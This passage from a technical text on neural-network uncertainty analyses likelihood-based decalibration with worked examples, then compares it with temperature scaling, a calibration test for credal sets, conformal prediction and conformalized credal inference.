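$$t_k^{\pm} \approx t^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\bigl(\log(1/\alpha) + g\bigr)}{V}}.$$

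The range is therefore centred on the calibrated fit rather than the network's output. If the network is already at the peak, $t^*$ and $g$ are both zero and the range depends only on $\alpha$ and $V$. Otherwise, $g$ widens the range as if the user had chosen a lower $\alpha$.

### Starting from a miscalibrated network

Suppose a two-class network gives the positive class a probability of 0.7 on all 100 examples, and 60 of them are positive. The curve is

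$$\Delta\ell(t) = 60t - 100\log(0.3 + 0.7e^t).$$

The gain in log-likelihood peaks at $t = -0.44$, where the probability is 0.6. The peak is 2.26, so calibration makes the labels $e^{2.26} = 9.6$ times as likely.

Decalibration with $\alpha = 0.147$ gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.73. It would have given 0.50 to 0.69 if the network had started at 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the interval is 0.49 to 0.70 rather than a single point, because the shifted network cannot lose any likelihood but can still improve the fit. The lower end is 0.49 because that probability fits the labels as badly as 0.7 does. Measured from the peak of the likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ amounts to a budget of only 0.10, or a confidence level of about 97 per cent.

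More data does not help:

| Examples and budget | Starting from 0.7 | Calibrated to 0.6 first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, $\alpha = 0.147$ | 0.46 to 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 100 examples, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.147$ | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 10,000 examples, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 10,000 labels, the right probability is almost certainly close to 0.6, yet the interval is still 0.21 wide. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, so most of this width comes from the network's miscalibration.

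The problem should be small for a network whose last layer has biases if the budget comes from its own training set, because training on log loss brings the network close to the peak likelihood on that set. This reasoning doesn't apply to CLIP, because Hofman and colleagues took its budget from CIFAR-10 images, and CLIP was not trained to make its probabilities for those ten classes match their frequencies. With 50,000 labels, sampling error alone would allow only small shifts unless the model was extremely confident. Miscalibration may therefore explain part of the width of CLIP's intervals, especially with the Swahili captions.

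One remedy is to measure $\alpha$ from the peak and keep the shifts with $\Delta\ell_k(t) \ge \Delta\ell_k(t^*) + \log\alpha$. This matches the definition of relative likelihood, which compares each model with the best one. However, the resulting interval can exclude the network's own prediction. In the example, it would exclude 0.7 for any $\alpha$ above 0.10. This exclusion is fair because the data contradict the prediction, though it may look odd to a user.

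### The puzzle at $\alpha = 1$

Hofman and colleagues prove that the credal set shrinks to a single distribution at $\alpha = 1$ if the best-fitting model is unique. The highest and lowest entropy in the set would then be equal, so every input would have zero epistemic uncertainty. Detecting unfamiliar images would be no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. But $\alpha = 1$ gave decalibration its best score on all five collections, including 0.894 on house numbers (SVHN) and 0.933 on clothing.

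The sets must have had some width, but Hofman and colleagues do not explain where it came from, so the two explanations that follow are inferences.

The first is residual miscalibration on the training set, as in the 0.7 example. Their network trained with weight decay, which would pull it slightly off the peak if it also applied to the biases. On a network that is very confident in training, a slight mismatch is enough. Let $A$ be the total probability that the network withholds from class $k$ on images of that class, and $B$ the total that it gives to class $k$ on all other images. If each of these errors is small,

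$$\Delta\ell_k(t) \approx A(1 - e^{-t}) - B(e^t - 1),$$

which is zero at $t = 0$ and again at $t = \log(A/B)$. With $A = 5$ and $B = 4$ over 50,000 images, $\alpha = 1$ allows every shift from 0 to 0.22. Only the ratio matters, so $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.4$ would allow the same range.

The second explanation is the numerical solver. Optimizers usually accept tiny violations of a constraint, and the curve is almost flat near its peak. If $V = 10$, a violation of one millionth allows shifts of about ±0.0004. Because the curve is so flat, a solver that starts at zero also has very little information about where to stop.

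Such narrow intervals would be useless as a statement of uncertainty, but they could still rank images well, because AUROC depends only on the order. In the two-class example from the previous section, an unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.6 and a familiar one 0.99. With shifts of ±0.01, their uncertainties are 0.0019 and 0.0009, so the unfamiliar image correctly gets the higher uncertainty. Much smaller shifts would give the same order, whereas large shifts reversed it.

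For small shifts, the width of a class's interval is close to $p_k(1-p_k)$ times the width of the allowed range. The ranking then depends on the network's ordinary probabilities and one constant per class. This would explain why decalibration, at its best, detects unfamiliar images about as well as the unmodified network.

The scores at $\alpha = 1$ were also less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.015 on SVHN compared with 0.003 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Either explanation would account for some instability, since the widths would depend on accidental details of each training run. Printing the fitted shifts would help to tell the two explanations apart. Residual miscalibration should leave one end of each range at zero and the other clearly away from it, while solver tolerance should leave both ends very close to zero.

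### Overconfidence that shifts cannot express

Using the training set hides a different kind of miscalibration. The CIFAR-10 network that Hofman and colleagues decalibrated had an expected calibration error of 0.04 on test images. Little of this error appears on the training images, which the network has nearly memorized, so the training likelihood does not favor correcting it.

Held-out data would not be enough either, because the family of shifts does not include temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class network gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 on 500 held-out images and 0.1 on another 500. The first group has 390 positives and the second has 110, so the true frequencies are 0.78 and 0.22. The predicted probabilities sum to 500, the same as the number of positives, so the best shift is zero. Decalibration at $\alpha = 0.147$ gives the first group a narrow interval, 0.88 to 0.92,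 that excludes the true frequency of 0.78. A temperature of 1.74 would correct both groups.

The same likelihood cut gives a range of plausible temperatures. The log-likelihood is concave in $\beta = 1/T$, so this range is a single interval, which in this example runs from 1.55 to 1.96. These temperatures map a prediction of 0.9 to between 0.75 and 0.80, an interval that contains the true frequency. But a prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at every temperature, so its interval has zero width no matter how few labels there are. Shifts, in contrast, move borderline predictions the most.

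One could vary both the scale $\beta$ and the shift $c$ by using $\text{softmax}(\beta z + c)$. The new logits are linear in $\beta$ and $c$, so the log-likelihood is jointly concave in them. The convexity results for decalibration carry over, and upper bounds remain easy to compute. With two classes, this means keeping every setting of the Platt scaling parameters whose likelihood, relative to the maximum, is at least the budget. There are two free parameters, so the budget for 95 per cent confidence falls from 0.147 to 0.05. The method would need held-out data, because if the classifier makes no errors on the training set, the likelihood keeps rising with $\beta$ and the plausible range has no upper limit. Hofman and colleagues tested only shifts, so it is unclear how much the extra parameter would help in practice.

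### Calibrating before decalibrating

A simpler way to combine the two is to calibrate the network first and then decalibrate the result. Fitting all the shifts puts the network at the peak for every class, so $\alpha$ has its intended meaning. Also fitting a temperature corrects the uniform overconfidence that the shifts leave in place.

Calibration and decalibration should use the same data. The earlier network gave the true class a probability of 0.999 on all 50,000 training images, which allowed shifts of ±0.61 at $\alpha = 0.147$. If fitting the temperature on a held-out set gives 2, the probability of the true class in training falls to 0.913, and the allowed shifts shrink to ±0.07. The network has become less certain on the same images and labels, but its intervals have become much narrower, so they make little sense as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

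When both steps use a calibration set, the intervals depend on the number of held-out labels. Suppose a calibrated ten-class network gives its predicted label a probability of 0.93 on each of 5,000 held-out images, the classes are equally common, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other labels. The allowed shifts are about ±0.24, and a probability of 0.5 has an interval of 0.44 to 0.56. This width describes uncertainty about the correction to the network, not how differently the network might have turned out with other training data, which an ensemble tries to estimate.

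### Testing whether a credal set is calibrated

Checking that a credal set contains the true distribution requires many labels per input. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier et al., 2025) proposes a weaker check that needs only one label per input. It considers a set of predictors calibrated if some mixture of its members is fully calibrated. The mixing weights may differ between inputs, since different members may be reliable on different inputs.

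The test first trains a small network to choose the mixture weights for each input, minimizing a proper score plus a penalty for calibration error. It then measures the mixture's calibration error on separate data. To estimate how large that error would be by chance, it repeatedly draws new labels from the mixture's own probabilities and measures the error again. If the real error exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the simulated ones, the test rejects the set. An earlier version used the same weights for every input and rejected too rarely.

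Jürgens and colleagues applied the test to ensembles of ten networks and to networks with dropout, which vary their predictions by randomly switching off units. On CIFAR-10, the test rejected two of the six sets with either of two measures of calibration error. On CIFAR-100, it rejected all six with a squared error but only one with an error based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Whether a set passes the test therefore depends heavily on the measure.

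A set that always contains the true distribution must also contain a calibrated mixture, so rejection is evidence that the set sometimes misses the true distribution. Passing is much less informative. The overall class frequencies are a calibrated forecast, so any set wide enough to include them for every input passes, as decalibration would at $\alpha = 0$. A single prediction of 0.7 for both groups of patients in the grouping-loss example would also pass, although it is wrong for each group.

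Jürgens and colleagues leave sets based on relative likelihood to future work, but the overconfident network above shows what the test could reveal about decalibration. On the first 500 images, every mixture predicts a probability between 0.88 and 0.92, while only 78 per cent of the images are positive. No choice of weights can bring the prediction down to 0.78, so the test should reject the set given enough data.

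### Temperatures chosen for conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also returns sets, but they are sets of labels. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data. For each calibration example, one common version adds up the predicted probabilities from the most probable class down to the true class. It then chooses a threshold so that at least 90 per cent of these totals are at or below it. For a new input, the set includes each class whose running total is at or below the threshold.

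The guarantee holds at any temperature, provided the threshold is fitted after scaling and on data that did not help to choose the temperature. A user can therefore pick the temperature that makes the sets smallest, even if it makes the probabilities worse. Suppose half of all inputs are ambiguous, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and half are clear, with 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06. These probabilities are exactly right, so the best temperature for log loss is 1. With a large calibration set and a target of 90 per cent:

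| Temperature | Labels per ambiguous input | Labels per clear input | Coverage | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 94.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 91.5% | 0.79 |

Halving the temperature makes the network overconfident, but it shrinks the average prediction set from 2 labels to 1.5 and still meets the coverage target. Coverage on the clear inputs falls from 94 to 88 per cent, which the guarantee permits because it applies only to average coverage.

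Hofman and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar trade-off between ways of scoring the labels. On microscope images of mouse bone, two conformal methods each had coverage of about 90 per cent, with average set sizes of 1.46 and 1.82. The larger sets contained at least 90 per cent of the annotators' votes on 79 per cent of the images, compared with 74 per cent for the smaller sets.

This use of temperature in conformal prediction, like decalibration, deliberately moves a network away from calibrated probabilities. A user of conformal prediction keeps one distorted map because it gives useful label sets, and ignores the probabilities. In decalibration, the distorted probabilities are the result, and the likelihood budget limits their distortion.

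### Credal sets with coverage guarantees

A Venn–Abers pair has a guarantee of the conformal kind, but decalibration does not, because its link to confidence levels is only approximate. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, by van der Laan and Alaa, extends the Venn–Abers guarantee from two-class problems to many other prediction tasks.

Conformal methods can also guarantee that a credal set contains a particular distribution, if that distribution is known on the calibration examples. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, do this for a small model that must run on a device without access to a larger model. They run both models on unlabelled inputs beforehand and record the divergence between their predictions. With 999 inputs and a target of 90 per cent, the 900th smallest divergence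 becomes the radius of the credal set. For a new input, the set contains every distribution within that radius of the small model's output, and it includes the large model's prediction with at least 90 per cent probability.

The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the small model's errors, but it applies to the large model's prediction, not the truth. If the large model is overconfident, the set covers an overconfident prediction. Huang and colleagues note that earlier methods instead used the true label distributions of the calibration examples. Vote shares from many annotators could estimate these distributions, but few data sets include such votes. The guaranteed probability is also an average over inputs, so coverage can be lower on an unusual group.

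Huang and colleagues can also turn the credal set back into a single prediction. They take the interval between each class's lowest and highest probability and choose a point the same fraction of the way along every interval, so that the chosen probabilities add up to 1. They report that this improved the small model's calibration with little loss of accuracy.

The same step sometimes turns decalibration into calibration. With two classes, it takes the midpoint of the interval. The network that predicted 0.7 when 60 per cent of examples were positive has an interval of 0.46 to 0.73. The midpoint is 0.59, close to the calibrated 0.6, because the allowed shifts are centred on the peak of the likelihood curve. For the uniformly overconfident network, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92 and the midpoint is still 0.90, although the true frequency is 0.78.
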